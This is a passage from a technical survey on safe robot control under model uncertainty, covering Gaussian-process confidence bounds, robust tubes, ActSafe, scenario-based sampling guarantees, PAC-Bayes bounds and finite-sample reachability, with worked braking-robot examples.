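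Robots have continuous states, and their plausible sets contain functions rather than tables of probabilities. Vignola and colleagues call the worst-case search over such functions generally intractable, and say that practical algorithms replace it with heuristics that lose the original guarantee. Robust methods also typically require engineers to change their training software substantially, according to the SPiDR paper by As and colleagues.

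### Building the set from data

The braking robot's set of plausible models is a range for one parameter. For a function learned from data, engineers need some limit on how the function can behave between data points. A Gaussian process sets this limit through its kernel.

A kernel k defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The space consists of weighted sums f(z) = Σ_i α_i k(z, z_i) and their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is

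‖f‖_k² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(z_i, z_j).

The norm limits both the size of the function and how fast it can change:

|f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖_k √k(z, z),

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ‖f‖_k √(k(z, z) − 2k(z, z′) + k(z′, z′)).

For the common squared-exponential kernel, k(z, z′) = s² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)), the second inequality limits the slope of f to ‖f‖_k s/ℓ. Suppose f is the error of a simulator's position forecast as a function of speed, with norm at most B = 2, s = 1 cm and ℓ = 0.5 m/s. The error then never exceeds 2 cm and changes by at most 4 cm for each m/s of speed.

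Vignola and colleagues use a simulator or earlier data to supply the GP's prior mean, so that B bounds the remaining mismatch with the robot. The confidence band for each coordinate, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is then

|m_n(z) − f⋆(z)| ≤ b_n σ_n(z), with b_n = B + √(2(I_n + 1 + ln(q/δ))),

where q is the number of state coordinates. Many papers write μ_n for the mean m_n and β_n for the multiplier b_n. The information gain I_n is the largest value that ½ log det(I + K/σ_w²) can take for the number of observations so far, where K holds the kernel values among the observed inputs and σ_w² is the noise variance.

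The resulting band is wide. With B = 2, four coordinates, δ = 0.01 and I_n = 20, b_n is about 9.3, so the plausible set extends more than nine standard deviations on either side of the mean. Since b_n grows with I_n, and I_n grows with the data, the band narrows only where σ_n falls faster than b_n rises.

The bound requires independent Gaussian noise of known variance, a kernel whose RKHS contains the difference between f⋆ and the prior mean, and a correct value for B. Functions in the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel have no kinks, but a braking robot's speed falls linearly and then stays at zero, so no finite B is correct unless the prior mean already contains the kink. Rougher kernels allow kinks but give wider confidence bands between data points. Whether the set contains f⋆ therefore depends on choices that data alone cannot determine.

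### Trusted domains around the data

Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, build the set without a kernel. They assume that the robot has no random noise and, like Chou and colleagues, limit how fast the model's error can change by a constant L_e. They keep the robot in a trusted domain, a union of balls around training points. If no point in the domain is further than h from its nearest training point, and the error at the training points is at most e, one bound covers the whole domain:

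w = L_e h + e.

To estimate L_e, Knuth and colleagues draw many pairs of points and record the steepest change in error between any pair. They repeat this and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the recorded maxima. Their estimate of L_e is this upper limit plus a margin chosen so that the estimate is too low with probability at most 1 − ρ. They check the fit with a standard statistical test, but passing the test does not prove that the distribution is right, and the stated probability holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. The method needs three such constants, so they put the overall confidence at ρ³, or about 93 percent for their ρ of 0.975.

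The planner accepts a step only if it stays inside the trusted domain and the robot can correct for the model error afterwards. At each step, the controller chooses the action that the model predicts will return the robot to the planned path immediately. The real robot misses by at most w, and the next action corrects that miss, so errors never build up. If every obstacle is further than w from the path, the plan is safe at every step.

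In simulation, the method moved a seven-joint Kuka arm from below a table to above it. The largest error in 20 plans was 0.107, within the bound of 0.111, and there were no collisions. A planner that used a learned model without a trusted domain produced a path that the arm could not follow, and the arm hit the table. A simulated quadrotor also avoided every obstacle in 500 plans, after training on 9 million data points. The arm's collision check tested only a sample of the positions within the error bound, so the theorem does not strictly guarantee the arm's safety.

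The one-step correction needs at least as many controls as state variables. A velocity-controlled arm can meet this requirement, but a car cannot, because it has only steering and acceleration to control its position, heading and speed. Chou and colleagues remove the requirement with a controller that pulls the robot back gradually. The possible error can then grow during a run, so the planner has to track it. They tested the controller in tasks with up to 22 state dimensions.

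### Tubes around the planned path

Robust tube methods require safety under every plausible model for a whole run. They begin with the set of states the robot might be in now and find every state it could reach in one step under any plausible model. Repeating the calculation produces a sequence of sets, called a tube, around the planned path. If the tube touches no obstacle, the robot won't touch one either. Planners often enlarge each obstacle by the radius of the tube. This is a form of constraint tightening, which means imposing a stricter limit on the model so that the original limit holds despite model error.

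With at most w of new error per step and a controller that multiplies existing deviations by a factor g, the radius of the tube follows the same rule as any compounding error:

R_{t+1} = g R_t + w.

The one-step correction of Knuth and colleagues has g = 0, so the radius stays at w. With g above 1, the tube keeps widening, and the planner soon runs out of free space. Knuth and colleagues criticize GP-based methods for the same problem, since their uncertainty regions grow without bound over long plans unless engineers already have a good feedback controller.

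A tube can also be much wider than the robot's possible paths, because the calculation allows any plausible model at each step. The tube therefore includes paths that switch from one model to another, even though the real robot follows the same model throughout.

Suppose a wheeled robot drifts sideways by an unknown but constant amount c, at most 1 cm per step in either direction. Its controller overcorrects, so that a deviation of 1 cm to the left becomes 0.8 cm to the right before the next drift. The deviation follows

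x_{t+1} = −0.8 x_t + c.

If the deviation starts at zero and c stays at 1 cm, the next deviations are 1, 0.2, 0.84 and 0.33 cm, and they settle at about 0.56 cm, so the robot never strays more than 1 cm from its path. The tube calculation, however, allows c to change sign at every step, so that each new drift adds to the overcorrection. The deviations are then 1, −1.8, 2.44 and −2.95 cm, and their size approaches 5 cm. A planner that relies on the tube would reject a gap with 3 cm of clearance, although the real robot could pass through it safely.

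Zhang and colleagues also define worst-case reward in a way that allows a different model from the set at every time step. This is appropriate if the robot's dynamics change during a run, for example when it drives over patches of damp floor. If the unknown is the robot's mass or a fixed misalignment of its wheels, the extra caution doesn't make the robot safer. Simulating complete runs, each with one model held fixed, avoids this unnecessary caution.

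### Learning while staying safe: ActSafe

A plausible set can also keep a robot safe while it collects the data that will shrink the set. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) begins with at least one policy known to be safe on the real system. After each run, it updates a Gaussian process (GP) and keeps only the models that fit inside the confidence bands from every run so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost under any remaining model.

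ActSafe first explores by choosing the policy in its safe set that will visit the states where the model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, pessimistic costs fall and more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of runs, the algorithm switches to maximising reward within the enlarged safe set. Exploration matters because the policy with the highest reward may lie outside the initial safe set, and a robot that only maximised reward might never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

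The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used during learning has an expected cost within the budget. It requires the GP conditions above, an initial safe policy, and dynamics and costs that change at a limited rate. It also guarantees that the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy among those it can reach. But the number of runs this requires grows at least with the sixth power of the run length T, so doubling T multiplies it by at least 64.

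In the theorem, a new policy can join the safe set only if it is close to one already there. The limit on their difference in cost includes, for every step, the term

T c_max · min{L_f ‖Δa‖/σ_w, 1},

where Δa is the difference between the two policies' actions and L_f limits how strongly the dynamics respond to a change in the action. For a run of 1,000 steps with c_max = 1 and a budget of 25, the average of L_f ‖Δa‖/σ_w can be at most 0.000025, even if the old policy has no cost at all. A safe set that grew in such small steps would be useless for a large neural network. The practical version instead accepts any policy whose pessimistic cost under the current confidence band is at most d. If the band contains the robot, the inequality at the start of this section still makes such a policy safe.

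In tests by As and colleagues on a simulated pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, the GP version incurred no cost in ten learning runs on either task. A version that planned with only the GP's mean broke the constraints, as did an exploration algorithm without safety limits. Pessimism reduced the final reward.

ActSafe also learned policies from camera images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. It exceeded the cost limit much less than three other algorithms, while earning slightly less reward than the best of them. In another test, it trained in one simulator and then continued in a second with different motor gearing or floor damping. Without pessimism and ActSafe's usual optimiser for enforcing constraints, the transfer was not always safe.

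These experiments support pessimism as a design principle, but they do not test the theorem, because the code does not search for the worst model. In the GP tasks, it instead simulates several runs and takes the highest cost among them, drawing each next state at random from the GP's prediction without the multiplier b_n. The code also replaces the strict constraint with a large penalty for exceeding the budget.

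Simulating a policy with a new error drawn at every step can understate the danger, whereas a tube tends to overstate it. If a robot without feedback has a constant sideways error of 1 cm per step, it is 100 cm off course after 100 steps. If each step's error is instead drawn independently with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the errors partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of only 10 cm. Even the worst of several dozen simulated runs would probably end up much less than 100 cm off course.

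The camera-based version departs further from the theorem. It replaces the GP with an ensemble of neural networks, and the code adds λ times the ensemble's disagreement to the cost, with λ tuned by hand. Before the safety requirement takes effect, the robot also collects 200,000 steps of data (200 full runs) with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, which As and colleagues compare to practice under supervision. A team that wanted to start on real hardware would need a padded room, a good simulator or some other way to make those runs harmless.

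## Guarantees from models sampled from a distribution

Robust methods must find the worst model in the plausible set, which is usually intractable for a neural-network policy on a robot with continuous states. With sampling, engineers instead put a probability distribution over models, draw some of them, run the policy in each, and infer from the number of failures how often the policy would fail in further draws.

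The test needs only a pass or fail for each run, so it works with any policy and any simulator, including one with contacts, delays and camera images. It needs no kernel, no rectangular set and no limit on how fast the dynamics can vary. The number of draws doesn't depend on how many parameters are uncertain, so a humanoid with sixty unknown masses, frictions and delays needs no more draws than the braking robot, which has one unknown, μ. The mathematics also holds for a finite number of draws from any distribution.

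The draws must be independent. This is easy in a simulator, which engineers can reset before every run. On real hardware, each sample needs a separate run, which takes time and money, so Samari and colleagues consider such methods mainly suited to simulators. Robot data are heavily correlated in time (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*), so a thousand readings from one real run do not count as a thousand independent draws.

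### Testing a fixed policy

Suppose a policy's violation probability under the sampling distribution is greater than ε. Each independent draw then passes with probability below 1 − ε, and all N draws pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. If the engineers choose N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β,

a policy that bad has at most a probability β of passing every draw. A policy that does pass them all therefore has a violation probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, N must be at least ln β / ln(1 − ε) = 687.3, so 688 draws are enough.

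In *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023) write the same result as ε = 1 − β^(1/N) and prove it for any control law that does not depend on the test samples.

Reducing ε takes many more extra draws than raising the confidence does. Lowering β from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of draws, to 1,375. With β kept at one in a thousand, lowering ε from 1 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies the number by ten, to 6,905.

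If some draws fail, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a bound. After k failures in N draws, the violation probability is at most

k/N + √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

with confidence 1 − β. The same formula bounds the average of any cost between 0 and 1, with the average observed cost in place of k/N, so it also suits an expected-cost budget. It is loose for rare failures. With N = 688 and β = 0.001, the square root is 0.071, so a perfect record proves only 7.1 percent instead of 1 percent. For pass-or-fail tests, engineers can do better by computing the exact binomial probability of seeing k or fewer failures. With one failure allowed, they need 920 draws to show ε = 0.01 at the same confidence.

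If the robot is subject to noise, each draw should include fresh noise as well as a fresh model. The resulting ε mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A violation probability of 1 percent could mean that every model fails in 1 percent of runs, or that 1 percent of models fail in every run. *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (Micheli and Lygeros, 2022) separates the two with Markov's inequality. If the overall violation probability is at most ε₁ε₂, then at most a share ε₂ of the models have a violation probability above ε₁, since a larger share would by itself push the overall probability above ε₁ε₂. A bound of 1 percent therefore shows that at most 10 percent of models fail in more than 10 percent of runs, and at most 2 percent fail in more than half of runs.

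### Choosing the policy with the same draws

A team that uses the sampled models to choose its policy can no longer treat them as an independent test of that policy. This weakens the guarantee only slightly for some problems, and not at all for braking.

Suppose the engineers draw 688 values of μ and set D to the longest stopping distance among them, which is the one for the lowest μ. Let q be the friction value that a new draw falls below with probability 0.01. The policy's violation probability exceeds 0.01 only if all 688 draws are above q, which has probability 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or just under 0.001. The engineers used the samples to choose the policy, yet ε and β are the same as for a policy fixed in advance.

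Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed the general version of this argument, the scenario approach, in the 2000s. The decision x consists of d numbers, and the engineers solve

minimise c(x) subject to f(x, ξ_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where ξ_i is the i-th sampled model and f is positive when x breaks the constraint. Both c and f must be convex in x. For the constraint, this implies that if two decisions are safe for a sampled model, every blend of them is safe too. Micheli and Lygeros also require that the problem always has a solution and that the best solution is unique. If

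Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β,

then the solution has a violation probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − β.

For d = 1 the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, which is the formula for a fixed policy. In general, the left side is the probability that a fixed policy with violation probability ε fails at most d − 1 times in N draws. Choosing d numbers from the samples thus costs as many draws as allowing a fixed policy d − 1 failures. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, that is 920 draws for two variables, about 2,260 for ten and about 13,400 for a hundred. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, give a simpler condition that is always sufficient:

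N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d).

The number d matters because of a geometric fact about convex problems. At most d of the sampled constraints hold the solution in place, and removing all the others would leave it where it is. In braking, only the lowest μ matters. This leads to a short proof of a weaker bound. Take any d of the samples and solve the problem with those alone. The answer doesn't depend on the other N − d samples, so if its violation probability is above ε, it passes all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^{N−d}. The true solution is the answer for one of the (N choose d) possible subsets, so the probability of a bad solution is at most

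(N choose d) (1 − ε)^{N−d}.

For braking, this would require 1,410 draws instead of 688. The sharper sum avoids the extra draws, but the reasoning is similar. If a few samples determine the solution, it has in effect passed an independent test on all the others.

Micheli and Lygeros use the theorem for robots with linear dynamics. Their controller plans several steps ahead and sets each input to a fixed amount plus a linear function of the disturbances so far. This keeps the problem convex whenever the cost and the constraints are convex in the states and inputs. With four states, two inputs and a plan of ten steps, the problem has d = 380 variables, and the simple condition requires 77,382 draws.

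### Why neural networks need something else

Convexity fails when a robot has to go around an obstacle. Steering 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right may avoid a pillar, but going straight, the average of the two, hits it. A neural network's actions depend on its weights in a far more complicated way, so the set of safe weights is almost never convex.

The main step of the proof then fails, because nothing limits the number of samples that determine the policy. A large network could satisfy the constraints in every sampled simulator by learning a separate response to each one, so its results there would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a new one. The number of weights does not provide the missing limit. For a network with 10,000 weights, the simple condition would require about two million draws, which a fast simulator could supply, but the theorem does not apply to such a network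 at any number of draws.

*Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies* (Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) trains neural policies in simulation and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how often they satisfy their constraints. For a small unstable system, it reports a lower bound of 99.51 percent. This figure appears to come from the same 33,330 simulated runs that trained the policy. If so, the runs are not independent of the policy, and the figure describes training performance without guaranteeing anything about new runs.

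The simplest fix is to freeze the policy once training ends and test it again in 688 new simulators. It doesn't matter how the policy was produced or how many weights it has.

A team whose policy fails this test will want to retrain and test again, but repeated attempts again risk selecting a policy that passed by luck. To account for this, the team can give attempt number k a failure allowance of β/2ᵏ, so that the allowances never total more than β. The first attempt then needs 757 draws, and each later one needs about 69 more than the last. Every attempt needs new draws because the team has learned from the old ones.

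A union bound lets the team test several candidates on the same draws. If the team fixes M candidates before drawing the samples, the probability that any bad candidate passes every draw is at most M(1 − ε)^N. For 100 candidates, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this requires 1,146 draws. The team may then deploy any candidate that passed them all. The required number of draws grows only with the logarithm of M, so a million candidates need 2,062.

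In principle, the union bound even allows the samples used for training to be reused for the guarantee, because computers store weights with finite precision and a given layout therefore has a finite number of possible networks. Drgoňa and colleagues use a network with 15,440 parameters for a simulated quadcopter. At 32 bits each, that allows 2⁴⁹⁴'⁰⁸⁰ different networks, and about 34 million draws would be enough for the bound to cover all of them at once. A network that passed on all 34 million would have a violation probability of at most 1 percent, whatever training method found it. But 688 new draws after training give the same guarantee, so this mainly shows that reusing training samples is possible but takes far more draws.

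### Counting the samples that mattered

Another repair keeps the idea that a few samples hold the solution in place, but counts them after the optimisation instead of deriving a limit from convexity. Lefringhausen and colleagues call a set of s samples a support sub-sample if solving the problem with those samples alone gives the same solution. Given such a set, they find the number t between 0 and 1 that satisfies

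(N choose s) t^{N−s} = (β/N) Σ_{m=s}^{N−1} (m choose s) t^{m−s}.

The violation probability is then at most 1 − t, with confidence 1 − β. Dividing β by N accounts for not knowing s in advance.

They tested this on a simulated system with two hidden states and unknown dynamics, planning 40 steps ahead with 200 sampled models. In one run, seven samples determined the plan, and the bound on the probability of breaking the constraint was 10.22 percent at 99 percent confidence. (The equation gives about 9.7 percent for these numbers, and 10.22 percent if β is half as large.) They repeated the procedure 100 times with new data. The solver found a plan in 81 cases, with an average bound of 11.0 percent, and four of the 81 plans broke the constraint. The average bound was about twice the observed rate of 4.9 percent, which is respectable for a nonconvex problem. Finding a plan took about six minutes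 on average, and computing its guarantee took more than four hours because the program had to repeatedly remove samples and solve the problem again.

The method requires a solver that returns the same solution whatever the order of the samples, and keeps that solution when a sample it already satisfies is added. Lefringhausen and colleagues note that methods relying on randomness, such as genetic algorithms, generally fail to meet these requirements. Ordinary reinforcement learning would fail too, since adding a simulator changes the course of training even if the policy trained without it would have been safe there. Retraining a large network hundreds of times to find a small support sub-sample would also take far more computation than testing the trained network on new samples.

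### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds allow the same samples to be used for training the policy and computing its guarantee, without requiring convexity or a special solver. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard term in learning theory for a guarantee with both a confidence and an error level, and "Bayes" refers to the use of a prior distribution over policies.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply the idea to robots. Before seeing any samples, the designer chooses a prior P₀ over policies. Training then produces another distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. Let C_S(P) be the average cost over N sampled environments, with costs between 0 and 1, and let C_D(P) be the expected cost over the distribution that produced those environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples,

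C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the policy distribution P from the prior P₀. The inequality holds for every P at once, so training can minimise its right side directly. The second term is large if P fits the samples only by moving far from the prior.

With 50 candidate policies and a uniform prior, the divergence is at most ln 50, or 3.9, even if P puts all its weight on one policy. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term is then at most 0.08. If training a large network produced a divergence of 500, the term would be about 0.5 and the bound would be nearly useless. Choosing a good prior is therefore a large part of using the bound well.

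Majumdar and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated wheeled robot that steers between cylinders using a depth sensor. Using 100 sampled obstacle courses to choose among 50 policies, they guaranteed a collision rate of at most 17.8 percent, and the measured rate over 100,000 new courses was about 8.7 percent. With 10,000 sampled courses, the guaranteed limit fell to 9.6 percent and the measured rate was 8.3 percent. They computed these bounds with a sharper form of the inequality. For a neural network that chose how a simulated arm should grasp objects, training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6 percent, and the arm grasped 82.0 percent of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the divergence term had a success rate of 78.0 percent and no guarantee, so the term seems to have improved performance too.

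Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone through real obstacle courses. The guarantee from 1,000 simulated courses was 88.6 percent success, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The theorem also applies only to the simulated drone flying new courses from the simulated distribution. They had fitted the drone's dynamics model to flight data, and the bound doesn't account for errors in that fit. Engineers could sample the uncertain dynamics too, since the theorem doesn't restrict what varies between environments.

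The bound limits an average over policies as well as environments, so an average collision rate of 12 percent could come from a distribution in which 12 percent of the policies always crash. Majumdar and colleagues accept that safety-critical uses may call for a single deterministic policy and leave that case to future work.

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, get the prior from human demonstrations. They train a network that turns a few hidden variables and the robot's observations into actions similar to those of the demonstrators. They then freeze the network and adjust only the distribution over the hidden variables, using environments not used to build the prior. Because only this distribution changes, the divergence can stay small even though the policy is a large neural network. They report much stronger guarantees than earlier PAC-Bayes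 work on robots, which chose the prior by simple rules or trained it from scratch without demonstrations.

### Sampled neural certificates

Engineers can also sample states instead of models. A certificate is a function V of the state that proves safety without simulating whole runs. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) look for a V that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, is at least b at every unsafe state, and decreases on average until the robot reaches its goal. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 or less and decreases on average has a probability of at most 1/b of ever reaching b. With probability at least 1 − 1/b, the robot therefore reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state.

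These conditions have to hold at every state, which is hard to check for a neural network. Kong and colleagues first train V by ordinary methods and then freeze everything except the last layer. V is linear in that layer's weights, so requiring the conditions at N sampled states gives a linear program, which is convex. The scenario theorem therefore applies, and d is now only the number of weights in the last layer. With a million sampled states, they certified a ten-dimensional system in 94 seconds. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions fail on at most 0.013 percent of the states. Going by the sample-size formula, the last layer had only about 45 weights.

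This final step was necessary because, in every test system, the network from ordinary training broke a condition at one or more sampled states.

In high dimensions, a set with only 0.013 percent of the region's volume can still be wide. In ten dimensions, a cube with that share of the volume has sides 41 percent as long as those of the whole region. The violating set may be less compact than a cube, but the theorem doesn't rule out that shape. The robot also doesn't visit states at random, and its policy could lead it into the set on every run. Kong and colleagues state that the bound of 1 − 1/b follows only if the conditions also hold inside the violating set. Their alternative method divides the region into cells and bounds V over each one, which leaves no part of the region unchecked, but it took almost 32 hours in five dimensions, the highest number it reached. Both methods assume that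 the dynamics are known, so neither certificate covers errors in the model.

### Removing the violation probability

Sampled guarantees in data-driven verification usually have this same form, with ε nested inside a confidence level. Samari and colleagues note that they stay probabilistic even when the system itself has no randomness. (Conformal prediction is a related way to turn a finite sample into a bound.)

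They also describe a way to remove ε. If the safety margin changes by at most a known amount between nearby cases, each successful test also covers the cases around it. Tests on a sufficiently fine grid then cover every case, so the guarantee is no longer probabilistic. If the test points are random, ε still disappears but β remains, because the draws might leave a gap.

Suppose the braking robot has D = 0.70 m and stops at least 2 cm short of the wall at every sampled μ. Between μ = 0.3 and μ = 0.7, its stopping distance changes by at most 2.27 m per unit of μ, so it also stops before the wall at every μ within 0.0088 of a sampled value. A grid of 23 tests is enough to cover the whole range. With 688 random draws, the probability of leaving any gap is at most about one in 80,000. If the draws leave no gap, the policy is safe on every floor in the range, whereas the original guarantee covered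 99 percent of them.

Ten uncertain parameters with 23 grid values each would require about 4 × 10¹³ tests. Removing ε therefore gives up the main advantage of sampling, that the number of draws does not grow with the number of parameters. It also requires a limit on how fast the margin changes, which may not exist because contact can make the outcome jump.

### From the draws to the real robot

The formulas hold for any sampling distribution, but the resulting guarantee applies only to the distribution the engineers used. With D = 0.60 m, the braking robot crashes on about 10 percent of floors if μ is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, so it would almost certainly fail a test of 688 draws. If the engineers instead drew μ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, only about 0.07 percent of draws would fail, and the same policy would pass all 688 with a probability of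 about 63 percent. Both tests are mathematically sound, but the robot crashes on a floor with μ = 0.32 whichever distribution the engineers use.

A guarantee for one distribution can carry over to another that is close enough. If no value of μ is more than r times as likely among the real floors as in the sampling distribution, the violation probability on the real floors is at most rε. For example, if the violation probability is at most 1 percent for floors spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, it is at most 4 percent for customers whose floors are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.4. Majumdar and colleagues derive a similar extension from a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. They trained on obstacles with radii that were on average 0.11 m smaller than in the test. With 5,000 sampled courses, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 percent and the measured rate was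 about 91.8 percent.

Engineers can also build the distribution from data. Zieglmeier and colleagues record the differences between their controller's predictions and the measured outputs, then add these errors to new predictions to create scenarios. In simulations of an aircraft and a system of two water tanks, this greatly reduced constraint violations. But they draw a separate error for each time step, so the scenarios do not reproduce errors that persist for a while.

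Lefringhausen and colleagues start with a prior over the parameters of the dynamics and draw models from the posterior, which is the prior updated with the robot's recorded inputs and outputs. Their theorem assumes that the real system is a draw from the prior and that the family of models contains it. When they replaced the correct family with a general-purpose one that could only approximate the dynamics, the formal guarantee no longer applied, although only two of 77 plans broke the constraint.

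These guarantees do not cover a particular robot. A single floor has all its probability on one value of μ, so no finite r relates it to the uniform distribution. In a typical set of 688 draws, the lowest μ is about 0.3006, which gives D = 0.678 m. If the real floor has μ = 0.3, the robot needs 0.680 m and touches the wall on every run, even though the 1 percent guarantee holds. Extending a sampled guarantee to one real robot requires a further assumption, for instance that some sampled model is close enough to the robot for their costs to be similar.

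## Drawing enough models that one is close to the real robot

Guarantees from sampled models apply to further draws from the same distribution, and the real robot is not one of those draws. Sampling can still protect a single unknown robot if enough models are drawn that one of them is almost certainly close to it. A policy that is safe on every sampled model is then safe on the close one, even if nobody knows which one that is, and a margin covers the difference between that model and the robot.

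Suppose the engineers of the braking robot draw values of μ uniformly from 0.3 to 0.7 and want at least one within 0.01 of the true value. This is least likely when the true value is 0.3 or 0.7, because draws can then fall on only one side of it. In that case, each draw lands within 0.01 with probability 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, and the chance that all N draws miss, 0.975^N, drops below 1 percent at N = 182. A difference of 0.01 in μ changes the stopping distance by at most 2.3 cm. If the robot stops at least 2.3 cm short of the wall on all 182 sampled floors, it stops in time on the real floor with 99 percent confidence, wherever in the range its μ lies, including at μ = 0.3, where the policy fitted to 688 draws without a margin touched the wall on every run.

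This confidence applies to one floor at a time. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, cover all possible inputs at once. They run the model on N sampled inputs, take the convex hull of the outputs and enlarge it by a padding ζ. Suppose the outputs change by at most L per unit of input, and the edge of the output set comes from the edge of the input set. The padded hull then contains every possible output with probability at least

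1 − K(1 − Λ)^N,

where K is the number of balls of radius ζ/(2L) needed to cover the edge of the input set, and Λ is the smallest chance that a draw lands within that radius of a given edge point. In braking, the edge consists of the two values 0.3 and 0.7, so K = 2. With 422 draws and a padding of 2.3 cm, the hull contains every stopping distance in the range with 99 percent confidence.

Both calculations require many more draws when more parameters are unknown. If six parameters each have a 0.025 chance of being close enough, all six are close in the same draw with probability 0.025⁶, and it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ draws to be 99 percent confident that at least one is close. A simulator running a million episodes per second would need more than five hours for that, and about 1,500 years with ten parameters. A scenario guarantee avoids this growth, but it doesn't cover a particular robot.

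### The chance that a random function lands close

In a learned dynamics model, the whole function f⋆ is often unknown, rather than just a few parameters, so the samples have to be functions. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, prove that a finite number of draws from a GP is still enough. They treat f⋆ as a fixed function, not as a draw from the GP. As in the GP confidence bound, they assume that the norm of the unknown part is at most a known number B.

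Their proof is easiest to follow for a single state coordinate and a GP that has seen no data. Let m be the GP's mean and h = f⋆ − m its unknown error, with norm at most B. Let G be a draw with the mean subtracted, and let ‖G‖_∞ be the largest size G reaches at any input. The small-ball probability is the chance that a draw stays within ζ of the mean everywhere:

P(‖G‖_∞ < ζ) = e^{−φ(ζ)}.

This equation defines the exponent φ(ζ), which grows as the tolerance ζ shrinks.

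The robot's function lies at a distance from the mean, where draws are rarer. To see how much rarer, suppose first that G is a single standard normal number and h is a number too. The normal density at x + h equals the density at x times e^{−h²/2} e^{−hx}. The values x and −x are equally likely, and averaging over the two turns the last factor into cosh(hx), which is never below 1. The chance that G lands within ζ of h is therefore at least e^{−h²/2} times the chance that it lands within ζ of zero. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) proves the same inequality for random functions, with the kernel norm in place of |h|:

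P(‖G − h‖_∞ < ζ) ≥ e^{−‖h‖_k²/2} P(‖G‖_∞ < ζ).

(Prajapat and colleagues print this lemma without the square on the norm, but their proof uses the square.)

Each draw therefore lands within ζ of f⋆ with probability at least

a = e^{−(B²/2 + φ(ζ))}.

All N independent draws miss with probability at most (1 − a)^N, so one of them is close with confidence 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − a).

For small a, this is roughly ln(1/δ) e^{B²/2 + φ(ζ)}. If the state has q coordinates, each with its own GP, the chances multiply, so the exponent becomes q(B²/2 + φ(ζ)).

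Draws from a GP can approximate f⋆ because, for common kernels, a draw has a positive chance of staying within ζ of any given continuous target. *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) points out that a draw has probability zero of belonging to the kernel's function space, which contains h, because draws are typically rougher than the functions in that space. But a rough function can still stay within ζ of a smooth one.

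The required number of draws grows quickly with the norm bound B because B is squared in the exponent. With B = 2, four coordinates and δ = 0.01, the shift alone contributes a factor of e⁸, so the formula would require about 13,700 draws even if every draw stayed within ζ of the mean. With B = 3, it would require about 300 million.

Prajapat and colleagues fit the GP to measurements before drawing from it, which changes both terms. The draws cluster more tightly around the mean, so the small-ball probability can only rise. A constant computed from the data replaces B²/2. That constant may be larger or smaller than B²/2, because the norm of the updated GP also includes the mean's squared errors at the data points, divided by the noise variance. If the measurement noise is unbounded, the constant is valid only with probability 1 − δ/2, and ln(δ/2) replaces ln δ.

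### How quickly the number of draws grows

For a bounded region of inputs, van der Vaart and van Zanten bound the small-ball exponent for two common kernels. With j inputs (state and action coordinates together) and a constant C that doesn't depend on ζ, the bounds are

φ(ζ) ≤ C (ln(1/ζ))^{1+j} for the squared-exponential kernel,

φ(ζ) ≤ C (1/ζ)^{j/ν} for a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν.

Prajapat and colleagues insert these into their formula. As ζ shrinks, N grows no faster than

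(1/ζ)^{C (ln(1/ζ))^j} for the squared-exponential kernel,

e^{C (1/ζ)^{j/ν}} for the Matérn kernel.

With six unknown parameters, N grows like (1/ζ)⁶. In the squared-exponential bound, the exponent itself rises as ζ shrinks, as if the number of parameters were increasing. The Matérn bound grows even faster. With five inputs and ν = 2.5, halving ζ multiplies the bound on φ by four. If that bound were exact and 100 draws gave 99 percent confidence at one tolerance, half that tolerance would take about a million draws, ignoring the shift term. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, so they better suit a robot with abrupt contacts, but they also require more samples.

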